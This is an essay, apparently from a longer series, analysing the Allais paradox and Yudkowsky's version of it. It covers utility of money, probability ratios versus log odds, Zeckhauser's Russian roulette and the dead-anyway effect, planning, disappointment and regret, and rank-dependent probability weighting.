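This is the opposite of the common pattern. To choose A near certainty and B at low odds, a person would need a u above 0.99 for the first choice and below 0.971 for the second. In Yudkowsky's version, both thresholds are 33/34, so a person with that u is indifferent both times. With 0.99, there is a gap between the thresholds, which makes the common pattern harder to defend. It is unclear from the comment which case gets A and which gets B, but the comment is right only if A goes with the low odds.

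The different answers are also consistent with the uniform measure. In both choices, B moves one percentage point of probability from $24,000 to nothing, which lowers expected utility by 0.01u. B also moves 99 points from $24,000 up to $27,000 in the first choice, but only 33 in the second. With u = 0.98, the person needs 49 points moved up for each point moved down, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second.

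In the common-consequence version of Yudkowsky's problem, the riskier option also carries a 1% risk of nothing, but only 33 percentage points of probability move up from $24,000 to $27,000, while the other 66 stay at $24,000. Its expected utility for our person is 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.98, or 0.9768, so she prefers the sure $24,000, which has a utility of 0.98. She would have accepted the 99% chance of $27,000. Michaelsullivan's change reduced the risk to one point, as in the second choice, but it also made the reward for taking that risk three times as large as in the second choice, because 99 points move up to $27,000 instead of 33.

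But he was right about the money pump. Yudkowsky's series of trades works only if the second pair of gambles is a scaled-down copy of the first, and 99% of 34% is 33.66%, not 33%. Changing the second pair to 34% and 33.66% would make it one. B would then be better in both choices for anyone with a u below 0.99, and a person could not consistently choose A in one pair and B in the other.

### What is a normal utility of money?

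Whether many people have a u between 0.971 and 0.99 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists often describe this with a family of functions called constant relative risk aversion, which *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) lists among the most commonly used in theory and practice. If x is a person's total wealth, its utility is

(x^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a)

or ln x when a = 1. The coefficient a measures how much the person dislikes risk. At a = 0 she cares only about the expected amount of money, and higher values make her more cautious. Her attitude to a gamble over a given percentage of her wealth stays the same as she gets richer.

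Consider someone with $10,000. Winning $24,000 would take her to $34,000 and winning $27,000 to $37,000. With logarithmic utility, u is ln(3.4)/ln(3.7), or about 0.935. The other coefficients in the table work the same way:

| Coefficient a | Utility of winning $24,000 | 100% or 99% | 34% or 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | B | B |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.935 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.967 | B | B |
| 3 | 0.985 | B | A |
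| 4 | 0.994 | A | A |

At this level of wealth, the choices differ for coefficients between about 2.1 and 3.4. No coefficient produces A followed by B.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of this coefficient from 92 studies. After correction for publication bias, they suggest a mean of 1 in economics contexts and between 2 and 7 in finance contexts. A coefficient of 3 is therefore high for economics but ordinary for finance. The studies infer the coefficient from how people's spending moves with the returns on their investments, so the estimates may not apply to a one-off prize.

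Wealth matters at least as much. Someone with $100,000 should choose B both times even if her coefficient is 7, because her u is only about 0.952. With logarithmic utility, a person's answers differ only if she owns less than about $550 in total, and A is the better choice in both cases only if she owns no more than about 20 cents.

The value of u also depends on what counts as wealth. One reader of *Zut Allais!* pointed out that a person's lifetime earnings are far larger than prizes of this size, so the value of a dollar should hardly change between winning and losing. On that view, almost everyone should choose B throughout. But for someone who has rent due and cannot borrow against future earnings, savings and the next few pay cheques may be all that matter, which makes a u of 0.98 quite believable. Another reader predicted that people would be more willing to take 1B if the prizes were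 $24 and $27. Any of the utility functions in the table would support that choice, because with such small prizes u is barely above 0.889 for a person with $10,000.

So a normal utility of money can make it reasonable to give different answers to the changed pair. If the low-odds gamble offers a worse exchange, some people can reasonably be more cautious at low odds than near certainty. To explain the Allais choices, the utility of money would have to make people more cautious near certainty than at low odds.

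### Ratios matter here, but log odds do not

Yudkowsky's gambles have one feature that makes ratios useful: each pays a single prize or nothing. If the safer option gives a chance p of the middle prize and the riskier one a chance q of the top prize, their expected utilities are p × u and q. The safer option is better when

u > q/p

Only the ratio of the two chances appears in this rule. Halving both of them changes nothing. Taking logarithms of the two expected utilities gives the same rule in the form of a distance:

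ln p − ln q > −ln u

The left side is the distance between the two chances on a scale of log probability. The right side depends only on the prizes, and is about 0.020 for a person with u = 0.98. The step from 0.99 to 1 is about 0.010 long, which is less than 0.020, so she takes B for the chance of the bigger prize. The steps from 0.33 to 0.34 and from 33/34 to 1 are both about 0.030 long, so she takes A in both of Yudkowsky's original choices.

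Michaelsullivan was therefore right that ratios decide choices like these, but this is a consequence of the uniform measure rather than an alternative to it. Switching from the safer to the riskier option moves p − q of probability down to winning nothing and q up to the top prize. A person switches if the amount moved up for each point moved down, q/(p − q), exceeds her exchange rate, u/(1 − u). This condition simplifies to q/p > u.

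The shortcut of comparing probability ratios stops working when a gamble has more than one winning prize, though counting points of probability still works. In Allais's problem, the ratios differ between the two choices, yet an expected utility maximiser must answer both the same way. The logarithm of a sum of probability-weighted utilities doesn't split into a part for the probabilities and a part for the prizes, so differences in log probability can't determine the choice.

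The move from ratios to log odds is a mistake even for single prizes. Log odds compare the chance of winning with the chance of losing, whereas the rule above compares one chance of winning with another. Here is what happens to the two steps in Yudkowsky's problem:

| Step | Ratio of the chances | Distance in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 to 0.34 | 34 to 33 | 0.19 decibels |
| 33/34 to 1 | 34 to 33 | infinite |

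The same u gives the same answer for these two bets. By the comment's standard, which treats bets as essentially the same when they span equal distances in log odds, they would be about as different as two bets can be.

We can also check the claim without using certainty. Doubling the odds raises a chance of 1/3 to 1/2 and a chance of 9/10 to 18/19, so both increases are the same distance in log odds. In each case, a person with u = 0.8 chooses between the middle prize at the higher chance and the top prize at the lower chance. In the first case she should take the middle prize, which is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the top prize is worth 0.333. In the second case she should take the top prize, which is worth 0.9, while the middle prize is worth about 0.758.

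Log probability and log odds are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when p is small. The log odds of p are ln p − ln(1 − p), and for small p the second term is almost zero. For example, the step from 0.033 to 0.034 is 0.130 decibels in log probability and 0.134 in log odds. Near 1, the first term is almost zero and the second is large, so the two scales differ most in the cases that the Allais paradox concerns.

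Agreement on ratios is also weaker evidence for expected utility than it may seem. A person who squares every probability before multiplying would compare 33² with 34² in both of Yudkowsky's choices, so she would also answer both the same way. The common-ratio effect, in which people move to the riskier option when both chances shrink by the same factor, is the pattern that needs explaining. Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* builds a theory of uneven weights on this effect.

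### Russian roulette

Kahneman and Tversky credit the economist Richard Zeckhauser with a version of the problem that uses Russian roulette. A person has to play with a six-chamber revolver and can first pay to have one bullet removed. Removing a bullet lowers her chance of dying by the same amount whether the gun holds one bullet (from 1/6 to 0) or four (from 4/6 to 3/6). Most people's intuition is that removing the only bullet is worth more.

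If money is worthless to the dead, expected utility implies the reverse. Dying is then the same outcome whatever she paid, so the only prize is surviving with the money she has left. Removing the only bullet multiplies her chance of surviving by 1.2, from 5/6 to 1. Removing one of four multiplies it by 1.5, from 2/6 to 3/6. By the ratio rule, she should be willing to pay more in the second case, even though this leaves her a smaller prize.

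To see how much more, suppose she has $90,000. Let dying have a utility of 0 and living with all her money a utility of 1. Living with no money has a utility of 0.5, and each dollar adds the same amount. The most she should pay is then:

| Bullets | Chance of surviving | Factor | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 5/6 to 1 | 1.2 | $30,000 |
| 2 to 0 | 4/6 to 1 | 1.5 | $60,000 |
| 4 to 3 | 2/6 to 3/6 | 1.5 | $60,000 |
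| 6 to 5 | 0 to 1/6 | infinite | $90,000 |

For example, with one bullet and no payment, her expected utility is 5/6. If she pays $30,000 for certain survival, she keeps two thirds of her money, so her utility is 0.5 plus two thirds of 0.5, which is also 5/6. With four bullets and no payment, her expected utility is 1/3. Paying $60,000 gives her a one-half chance of a life with a utility of 2/3, so her expected utility is again 1/3.

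The sums depend on the assumed utilities, but the ranking holds if she prefers living to dying and more money makes her life better. The exception is a person who would give up all her money to remove the only bullet, because she would also give it all up to remove one of four and so would pay the same in both cases.

The second and third rows match, and form a well-known variant of the puzzle. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the argument for paying the same amount in both cases, provided the player has no heirs and her money disappears when she dies. The economist Steven Landsburg works through it in *Another Rationality Test* (2011) and reports that almost everybody would pay more to remove both of two bullets than one of four.

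His argument uses a three-chamber revolver as an intermediate step. Removing both bullets from a six-chamber revolver that holds two takes away a one-third chance of death. Removing the only bullet from a three-chamber revolver does the same, so the player should pay the same amount for either. He then adds a coin toss. On tails the player is executed, and on heads she plays with the three-chamber revolver. Removing its bullet makes a difference only on heads, so she should still pay the same amount. This game has the same odds as a six-chamber revolver with four bullets, one of which she can remove. The three bullets that must stay give her a one-half chance of death whatever she does, and the fourth is one bullet among the other three chambers.

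The argument uses the independence axiom at the coin toss, which replaces a choice with a 50% chance of facing that choice and a 50% chance of execution. Yudkowsky's second pair is likewise a 34% chance of facing his first. The axiom applies only if execution is equally bad whether or not you have paid, so the argument needs the condition about heirs.

### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call the reason for the higher price the "dead-anyway" effect. A person who is likely to die has less use for her money, so she gives up less by spending it. Somebody with a fatal disease may therefore rationally spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure. Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin (1980), in *The Economic Value of Changing Mortality Probabilities*, had already concluded that there is no single value per life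 saved, because what people will pay depends on the initial chance of death as well as the size of the reduction.

The uniform measure is consistent with a person paying twice as much for one sixth of probability in one case as in another. In the example above, removing a bullet adds exactly 1/6 to her expected utility in both cases, before we subtract the effect of the payment. If she removes the only bullet, she is certain to live and miss the money she spent. If she removes one of four, she has only a one-half chance of living to miss it. Each dollar she spends then lowers her expected utility by half as much, so she will pay twice as much for the same improvement in her chances.

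This can happen even if money keeps some value after death. Pratt and Zeckhauser give an example in which a person with wealth of 50 units has a utility of ln w if she dies and 10 + 5 ln w if she lives, where w is her remaining wealth. She would pay 15.7 units to cut her risk of death from 25% to 18.75%. Using the same function, we calculate that she would pay about 57% of her wealth to remove the only bullet and about 76% to remove one of four.

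They also describe a "high-payment" effect, which works in the opposite direction when a risk falls on fewer people. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to eliminate one tenth of an expected death, but a single resident who bore all of that risk would be unlikely to pay that much, because each remaining dollar matters more to a person as they spend more. In their calculations, which effect is larger depends largely on the size of the reduction in risk. The amount someone would pay for a change in probability is therefore a poor measure of how large they think the change is.

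For public spending, they recommend correcting for the dead-anyway effect. When a government spends money it has raised from everyone, it shouldn't spend more on a patient just because her own dollars have lost their value to her. They ask what spending plan people would agree to before knowing their own wealth or risks. If everyone has the same wealth, and the lives saved are equally long and good, then under the best plan the last dollar spent at each level of risk reduces risk by the same amount, so a point of survival probability counts equally wherever it falls.

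All of this assumes that money is worth more to a person if she lives than if she dies. That may not hold for parents of young children, whose families would lose their earnings as well as whatever they had spent on removing bullets. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that the effect can reverse when a person cares about her heirs, depends on income that would stop at her death and cannot buy life insurance. A dollar may then be worth more if she dies, so the greater the danger, the more reluctant she should be to spend money on reducing it.

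We can add this to the roulette example by changing what a dollar is worth after her death, compared with what it is worth if she lives:

| Value of a dollar if she dies | Price of going from 1 bullet to 0 | Price of going from 4 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| The same as if she lives | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Three times as much | $30,000 | $15,000 |

A player in the bottom row shares the popular intuition that removing the last bullet is worth more, and she complies with expected utility theory. The middle row perhaps shows the uniform measure most clearly, because a player to whom losing a dollar matters equally in every outcome will pay the same amount for equal reductions in risk.

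The evidence on which row describes real people is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a 1987 questionnaire study in which people usually offered more for a reduction when the initial risk was smaller. They note that concern for heirs could explain this. Giving extra weight to the last step to safety would produce the same answers. Breyer and Felder also cite a large panel study that found no significant link between measures of risk, such as age and recent hospital stays, and the value people put on money, which casts some doubt on the dead-anyway effect in practice.

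So the utility of money can justify the popular answer to the roulette question, at least for people with dependants, because the player pays before the shot, which reduces what she leaves behind if she dies. In the Allais choices nobody pays anything, and a person who wins nothing has the same wealth whichever gamble she picked. Any difference in value between the two losing outcomes has to come from something other than money, such as how it feels to have turned down a certain prize.

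## Can planning or feelings about certainty justify the Allais choices?

People who defend the Allais choices often argue that money is not the whole outcome. A person who is certain to get a prize can plan around it, but if she is only likely to get it, her plans may go wrong. Losing may also feel worse when she could have had a prize for certain. Both defences keep expected utility theory but apply it to outcomes that include more than money.

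### Planning before the draw

Suppose a woman will learn the result of one of Yudkowsky's gambles next month, but has to decide this week whether to sign a contract to rent a shop. If she signs and wins, she can open the shop. If she signs and loses, she owes rent that she can't pay. If she doesn't sign, somebody else gets the shop, and a prize is still welcome but less useful. Her utilities are:

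| | Wins $24,000 | Wins $27,000 | Wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1 | 1.02 | −0.5 |
| Doesn't sign | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0 |

For each gamble, she works out the expected utility of both plans and chooses the better one:

| Gamble | If she signs | If she doesn't | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: $24,000 for sure | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1B: 33/34 chance of $27,000 | 0.975 | 0.602 | 0.975 |
| 2A: 34% chance of $24,000 | 0.01 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
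| 2B: 33% chance of $27,000 | 0.0016 | 0.2046 | 0.2046 |

She therefore takes 1A and 2B, the Allais pattern. Her exchange rate depends on her plan. If she has signed, winning nothing instead of $24,000 leaves her 1.5 worse off, while winning $27,000 instead leaves her 0.02 better off. She therefore needs 75 points of probability moved from $24,000 to $27,000 for each point moved from $24,000 to nothing. If she hasn't signed, she needs only 30. Yudkowsky's riskier options, 1B and 2B, both offer 33, which is enough for her only if she hasn't signed.

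Planning can also explain why tickets that pay the same whichever option she picks should affect her choice. In the common-consequence version, where 66 of the 100 tickets pay $24,000 either way, she would sign even if she took the riskier option. That option is then worth 0.9916 to her, less than the sure $24,000. If the 66 common tickets pay nothing instead, signing is a bad idea and she prefers the riskier option. The common tickets determine whether she will have rent to pay if she loses, even though they don't change the difference in money between her options.

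She complies with expected utility theory as long as we describe the outcomes fully. "Nothing, with rent to pay" and "nothing, without rent to pay" are different outcomes with different utilities. Her choices violate the independence axiom only if we describe the outcomes by the money and leave out the contract.

Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), in *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, studied this problem for people who must make spending decisions before a lottery pays out. *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) summarises the earlier work as showing that such a lottery's utility does not equal its expected utility. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, called the resulting rankings of lotteries induced preferences, because they depend on the decisions a person makes while waiting as well as on her underlying preferences.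 Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, analysed such rankings, in which a delayed lottery is worth the expected utility of the best action available before the draw.

### Why the paid switches do not catch her

Yudkowsky's money pump starts with a 100-sided die at noon. The game continues only if the die shows 34 or less, and the player can pay a penny to switch between the two gambles both before and after the roll. Somebody who wants B before noon and A afterwards pays twice and ends up where she started. Whether the woman with the shop does this depends on when she has to sign:

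| Contract due | A, before the die | B, before the die | A, if the game continues | B, if the game continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the die | 0.34 | 0.332 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Before the die | 0.204 | 0.2046 | 0.60 | 0.602 |

If the contract isn't due until after the die roll, she can wait and sign only if the game continues. Setting A then gives her a 34% chance of an outcome worth 1, and setting B gives her a 34% chance of a gamble worth 0.975. She prefers A before and after the roll, so she never pays. If the contract is due before the roll, she doesn't sign, and she prefers B both times. She might pay a penny to switch to B, but she won't pay to switch back.

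She values a 34% chance of $24,000 differently depending on when she learns the result. It is worth 0.34 to her if the die is rolled before the deadline and 0.204 if it is rolled afterwards. The principle of compound lotteries, which equates a two-stage draw with a single draw that has the same final chances, therefore fails for her when the deadline falls between the stages. This is reasonable, because she can use the result of the first stage. She would give up some of the prize to have the die rolled earlier.

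### How much of the paradox can planning explain?

A chance p of winning $24,000 is worth 0.6p to her if she doesn't sign and 1.5p − 0.5 if she does, so signing is the better plan when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. Each percentage point is worth 0.006 below that level and 0.015 above it. The same upward bend appears with any other set of plans, because each plan's value is a straight line in p, and the highest of several straight lines can only get steeper as p rises.

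Sarver (2018), in *Dynamic Mixture-Averse Preferences*, bases a theory on a similar idea, that raising the chance of a good outcome makes further increases more desirable. His example is a worker who can raise her chance of promotion through extra effort. If the same effort always adds the same number of percentage points, she will work harder when it would make the promotion certain than when her chances are low. In insurance, people typically pay much less than half the price of full cover for a policy that has a 50% chance of paying a claim. Sarver's theory also allows for this behavior, which is difficult to explain with expected utility over money.

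But an upward bend doesn't by itself give certainty a special value. In the shop example, going from 98% to 99% is worth as much as going from 99% to 100%. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, accepts that certainty helps people make plans, but points out that the benefit grows smoothly with confidence instead of jumping near 100%. The bend can be close to certainty if a failed plan is ruinous, though few people have a plan like that which depends on a gamble. If signing and losing had a utility of −40 instead of −0.5, for example, she would sign only when her chance of winning was above about 99%.

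Yudkowsky's other reply is that his game lasts a minute, which leaves no time for life decisions that depend on the result. Allais's question, however, gives no time for the draw. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, one participant argued that delay matters most, but that information can have value even when the result is immediate. An experimenter can eliminate the delay by paying subjects on the spot. If they still choose A and D, it's hard to attribute their choices to plans they would have made while waiting.

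Plans that nobody else can see are harder to rule out. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a student who prefers one school to another wherever she lives, but wants to know where she is going before she chooses a house. They also describe a worker who can't save or borrow but still wants early news about a promotion. She might be choosing durable goods to suit her future income, or preparing herself mentally. They prove that any preference for early news that meets their axioms can be represented as if the person took a hidden action between two stages of news. An observer who sees only someone's choices between lotteries therefore can't tell a plan from a simple dislike of waiting.

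Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) designed an experiment to separate the wish to plan from feelings about waiting. Their lotteries affected how long subjects spent on a tedious task or watching YouTube. Early news about income can help a person plan, but when the news tells her exactly how she will spend her time, she has nothing left to change. If she still wants to know early, she must care about the wait itself.

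### Disappointment

The feelings defence changes the description of the losing outcome. In Allais's problem, suppose that winning nothing from D has a utility of 0, but winning nothing from B, after giving up a sure $1 million, has a utility of −r. If $1 million has a utility of u and $5 million a utility of 1, a person prefers A to B when

u > 0.10 + 0.89u − 0.01r

She still prefers D to C when u is below 10/11. The two preferences are now compatible if r is greater than 10 − 11u. They no longer contradict each other because "nothing" in the first choice and "nothing" in the second now count as different outcomes.

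This also gives us a way to calculate how bad the feeling has to be. The unit is the whole difference in utility between winning nothing and winning $5 million:

| Utility of $1 million | r has to be more than |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 4.5 |

If a person is already close to indifferent between A and B, a fairly small disappointment is enough to justify choosing A and D. For others, the disappointment would have to be extraordinarily strong. The third row roughly describes someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility. For disappointment to justify her choosing A and D, losing after choosing B would have to feel about as bad as losing all but 16 cents of her savings.

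In the 1980s, economists developed theories in which the lottery determines the size of the disappointment. Bell (*Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, 1985) and Loomes and Sugden (*Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, 1986) proposed that people compare what they get with what they expected, and feel disappointed if it is worse and elated if it is better.

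We can apply a simple version to Allais's problem. Let the person's expectation be the lottery's ordinary expected utility, and subtract 0.3 times the shortfall whenever an outcome falls below it. With u = 0.9, the results are:

| Lottery | Expected utility without disappointment | Average loss from disappointment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.901 | 0.003 | 0.898 |
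| C | 0.099 | 0.0264 | 0.0726 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.027 | 0.073 |

Disappointment changes her choices from B and D to A and D. Her disappointment is 0.27 if she loses with B, where she expected a utility of 0.901, but only 0.03 if she loses with D, where she expected 0.1. With u = 0.9, any multiplier between about 0.10 and 0.53 gives the Allais pattern. A larger one makes her choose C over D, because the extra disappointment from D then outweighs its small advantage.

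### Regret

People feel regret by comparing what they got with what another choice would have paid. A reader of *The Allais Paradox* suggested that regret explains the Allais choices in Yudkowsky's version, because a person who loses with 1B knows she would have won with 1A, while a person who loses with 2B can tell herself she would probably have lost anyway.

This is a good description of how the two losses feel, but it doesn't always produce the Allais choices. In 1982 Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden published theories in which a person compares her payoff with what the other option would have paid in the same circumstances. Suppose all four of Allais's lotteries use the same numbered tickets. The possible regrets on the first 11 tickets are then the same in both choices, and on the other 89 there is nothing to regret. A person who fits these theories will therefore choose either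 A and C or B and D.

If C and D use separate draws, the answer can change, because there is an 8.9% chance that D would pay $5 million while C pays nothing. Someone who chose C would then have nothing when they could have had $5 million. Regret can produce the Allais pattern if this feels worse than having nothing instead of $1 million and having $1 million instead of $5 million combined.

Regret could also matter with shared tickets if the person never sees which ticket was drawn. In Yudkowsky's version, only one of the 67 losing tickets in 2B would have won with 2A. If she knows only that she lost with 2B, the chance that she would have won with 2A is about 1.5%, and she may not feel even 1.5% of the full regret. So a defence based on regret depends on what people learn after the draw, which the standard statement of the problem doesn't specify.

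Some readers of the post worried about what other people would say. One didn't want to have to explain how he had lost $24,000 on a gamble, and another said he might take 1B if he could keep the loss private. A person with a reputation for recklessness can lose friends or a job. These are ordinary consequences, and there is no reason to leave them out of the outcome.

### The value of feeling certain

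Another reader proposed adding a utility c for certainty itself. If u is the utility of $24,000 on a scale where $27,000 is worth 1, a person can then choose 1A and 2B when u is below 33/34 and u + c is above it. If every dollar is worth the same to her, she has to value certainty at more than about $2,200, the difference between the average payoff of 1B and the sure $24,000.

The effect of a fixed bonus of this sort depends on when it applies. Suppose it is 0.1 and applies only when a person knows exactly what she will get. With u = 0.889, the sure $24,000 is then worth 0.989, while a coin toss between $24,000 and $27,000 is worth only about 0.944. She would turn down the coin toss, although it can't pay less than $24,000. Applying the bonus whenever she is certain to win something avoids this result. But as a commenter pointed out, we would still have to say whether the bonus applies at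 a probability of 0.999 and, if so, how it shrinks as the probability falls.

Some of the appeal of a sure payment may come from distrust. Several readers noted that a person can easily check whether she has received $24,000, but can't easily check whether the dice were fair. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the organiser will cheat her out of any prize that depends on a draw. This reduces her chance of winning 1B to about 92%, and reduces her chances of winning 2A and 2B in the same proportion. With u = 0.95 she should now take 1A and 2B. These choices need no bonus for certainty, because they follow from her believing that her chances are lower than the stated probabilities.

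Yudkowsky (2017) accepts that a person may value the feeling of certainty for its own sake, but thinks this puts her outside expected utility theory, in which probabilities multiply utilities and don't have utilities of their own. In his example, she chooses between a sure $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. Apart from the feeling of certainty, the sure million is better only if the next $4 million would improve her life by less than one ninth as much as the first million. If they would improve it by more, she is giving up part of that improvement for a minute of comfort. He allows that feelings during the decision might be what matters most when someone buys a stuffed animal, but doubts that they should decide a choice about millions of dollars or human lives.

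This reply works well against the comfort a person feels before the draw, but less well against disappointment, which can last for years. One reader of the earlier post replied that people shouldn't feel bad about a loss if they are sure they decided correctly. That is sensible advice, but a person who knows she can't follow it has a reason to take her future misery into account. She should still weigh it against the money she may be giving up, and the calculations for disappointment suggest that the feeling would often have to be very strong to outweigh the money.

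### When are two outcomes really different?

If we can add a feeling to an outcome whenever someone's choices look inconsistent, expected utility theory no longer rules anything out. One reader of *The Allais Paradox* described a utility function that ranks options by their labels, with 1A above 1B and 2B above 2A. Another wrote that "Anything can be rational with a sufficiently weird utility function", and asked whether people would stand by their choices once they understood the argument against them.

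In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular, but he replies that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains. If we always accept replies like this, no set of preferences can be circular.

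Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether it is reasonable for him to mind being a coward. The same test applies to the Allais choices. If it is reasonable to mind losing after giving up a sure million, the two losing outcomes are different and the choices don't violate independence. If it isn't, the outcomes are the same and the person is making a mistake, so Broome keeps the axiom in both cases.

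His rule prevents the theory from becoming empty, but it also means that we cannot tell whether a person's choices are consistent from their form alone. We first have to decide what it is reasonable to care about. Two people who agree on all the axioms and arithmetic will still disagree about whether A and D conflict if one thinks disappointment is a good reason and the other thinks it is a weakness.

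Redescription also causes a technical problem. Theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's derive utilities by assuming that a person can compare every lottery over the outcomes. If "nothing, after giving up a sure million" counts as an outcome, those lotteries include a 90% chance of it in a choice where nobody offered her a sure million. No such lottery can exist, and it's unclear what her preference about it would be.

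Bradley and Stefánsson (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Desirability* that a person may care about what might have been, and not only about how it makes her feel. Winning nothing can be worse when she could have had a guaranteed million, just as many people think it is worse for a patient to die when a doctor could easily have saved him. Richard Jeffrey assigned desirability to propositions instead of treating outcomes as separate prizes, and Bradley and Stefánsson extend his theory to propositions about what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. Someone who chooses A and D can then maximise desirability, although she doesn't maximise expected utility over what actually happens.

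This makes the Allais choices understandable, but not compulsory, or even reasonable for everyone who makes them. A critic can ask why a possibility that never came about should make the actual outcome worse. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that people do have such concerns and that decision theory should be able to represent them. Broome's question of whether it is rational to have them remains open.

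### A choice for a charity

We can remove disappointment by changing who gets the money. Suppose the same four lotteries pay a charity that the chooser cares about, and she will never learn the result. The charity's staff don't know about the lotteries, so they can't plan around them or feel disappointed if the charity gets nothing.

Someone who chose A and D for herself because she feared disappointment should now choose either A and C or B and D, depending on what the charity would do with the money. If it could use every dollar equally well, u is 0.2 and she should choose B and D. If $1 million would save it from closing and the other $4 million would add very little, she should choose A and C.

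If she still chooses A and D, she may want the comfort of knowing that the charity got its million. Never hearing the result would make this advantage of A last longer, because after choosing B she would always have a slight doubt. To remove the comfort as well, she could leave her choice in a sealed instruction that takes effect after her death. If she would still choose A and D, her reason can't be anything she would feel after the draw. She could say that it is worse for the charity to get nothing when it could have had a guaranteed million, as Bradley and Stefánsson's theory allows. Otherwise, she is giving extra weight to the last point of probability itself.

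## Can probability be weighted unevenly without choosing a plainly worse option?

Someone who still chooses A and D for the charity, with no plans or feelings at stake, may give more weight to the last point of probability than to others. To show that she is mistaken, a critic could look for a single choice in which her weights lead her to take a plainly worse option. Whether such a choice exists depends on how she applies the weights.

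We can call a lottery "plainly worse" than another if it is stochastically dominated by it. One lottery dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of an outcome at least that good, and for some level a higher chance. Someone who prefers better outcomes has no reason to choose the dominated lottery, whatever her attitude to risk.

### Weighting each outcome separately

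The simplest way to use a weighting function is to replace each probability p with w(p) and otherwise calculate as before:

w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ)

Let utility equal money, and suppose w(0.5) = 0.6. An even chance of $99 or $98 then has a value of 0.6 × 99 + 0.6 × 98, or 118.2. A sure $100 has a value of 100, so a person who uses this rule turns it down for a lottery that can't pay more than $99.

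The two weights in this example add up to 1.2, so she overvalues the lottery. If the weights add up to less than 1, she undervalues it. With w(p) = p², for example, an even chance of $101 or $102 has a value of only 50.75, so she would rather have a sure $100, which is less than either prize. The 2001 paper *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* instead starts from weights that are never negative and always add up to 1.

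Dividing each weight by the total doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a person squares each probability, divides each square by the total, and considers a 50% chance of $100. She values it at 50. If we raise the prize to $101 for half of her winning chances, she has a 25% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $101 and a 50% chance of nothing. Her weights are then 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the improved lottery is worth only 33.5 to her.

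Separate weighting leads to dominated choices for every uneven w. If a lottery offers a chance p + q of $100, lowering the prize by a tiny amount on the part q splits it into two prizes, with weights w(p) and w(q). If w(p) + w(q) is greater than w(p + q), the split adds more value than the tiny cut removes, so the worse lottery gets the higher score. If w(p) + w(q) is less than w(p + q), raising the prize by a tiny amount on the part q gives the better lottery the lower score. To avoid both mistakes, the weights of two chances must always add up to the weight of the combined chance. Every point of probability then has the same weight, so w(p) = p.

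Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this problem in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose, by adding an editing stage in which people discard dominated options. But discarding them can make preferences circular. If w(0.5) = 0.6, a person prefers an even chance of $99 or $98 (weighted value 118.2) to an even chance of $180 or nothing (108), and prefers that gamble to a sure $100. Neither comparison involves dominance. But the sure $100 dominates the lottery over $99 and $98, so the person choosing between those two takes the $100.

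### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, took a different approach, now called rank-dependent utility. It applies w to the probability of getting at least a given outcome. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, and let Pⱼ be the chance of getting xⱼ or better. The lottery's value is

V = u(x₀) + w(P₁)[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

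where w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. We start with the worst outcome, which the person is certain to equal or beat, and add each possible improvement, weighted by her chance of getting it. With w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

In the lottery over $99 and $98, she is certain to get at least $98 and has a 50% chance of one more dollar. With w(0.5) = 0.6, she values the lottery at 98 + 0.6 = 98.6, so she takes the sure $100. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the better one has a weight of 0.6 and the worse one a weight of 0.4. An outcome's weight now depends on its rank in the lottery, and the weights add up to one.

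If w is increasing, this rule never selects a dominated lottery. A dominating lottery gives at least as high a chance of every improvement and a higher chance of some, so none of the terms in its sum is smaller and at least one is larger. Easwaran (2026) gives another explanation in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. We can turn any dominated lottery with finitely many outcomes into the lottery that dominates it by splitting some outcomes and improving some of the parts. Splitting an outcome doesn't change the rank-dependent value, and improving a part raises it, because every part has a positive weight.

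The function w(p) has to keep increasing as p goes from 0 to 1. If w(p) were 0 for every probability below 1, a person would care only about the worst possible outcome. A 99% chance of $5 million would then be no better to her than nothing.

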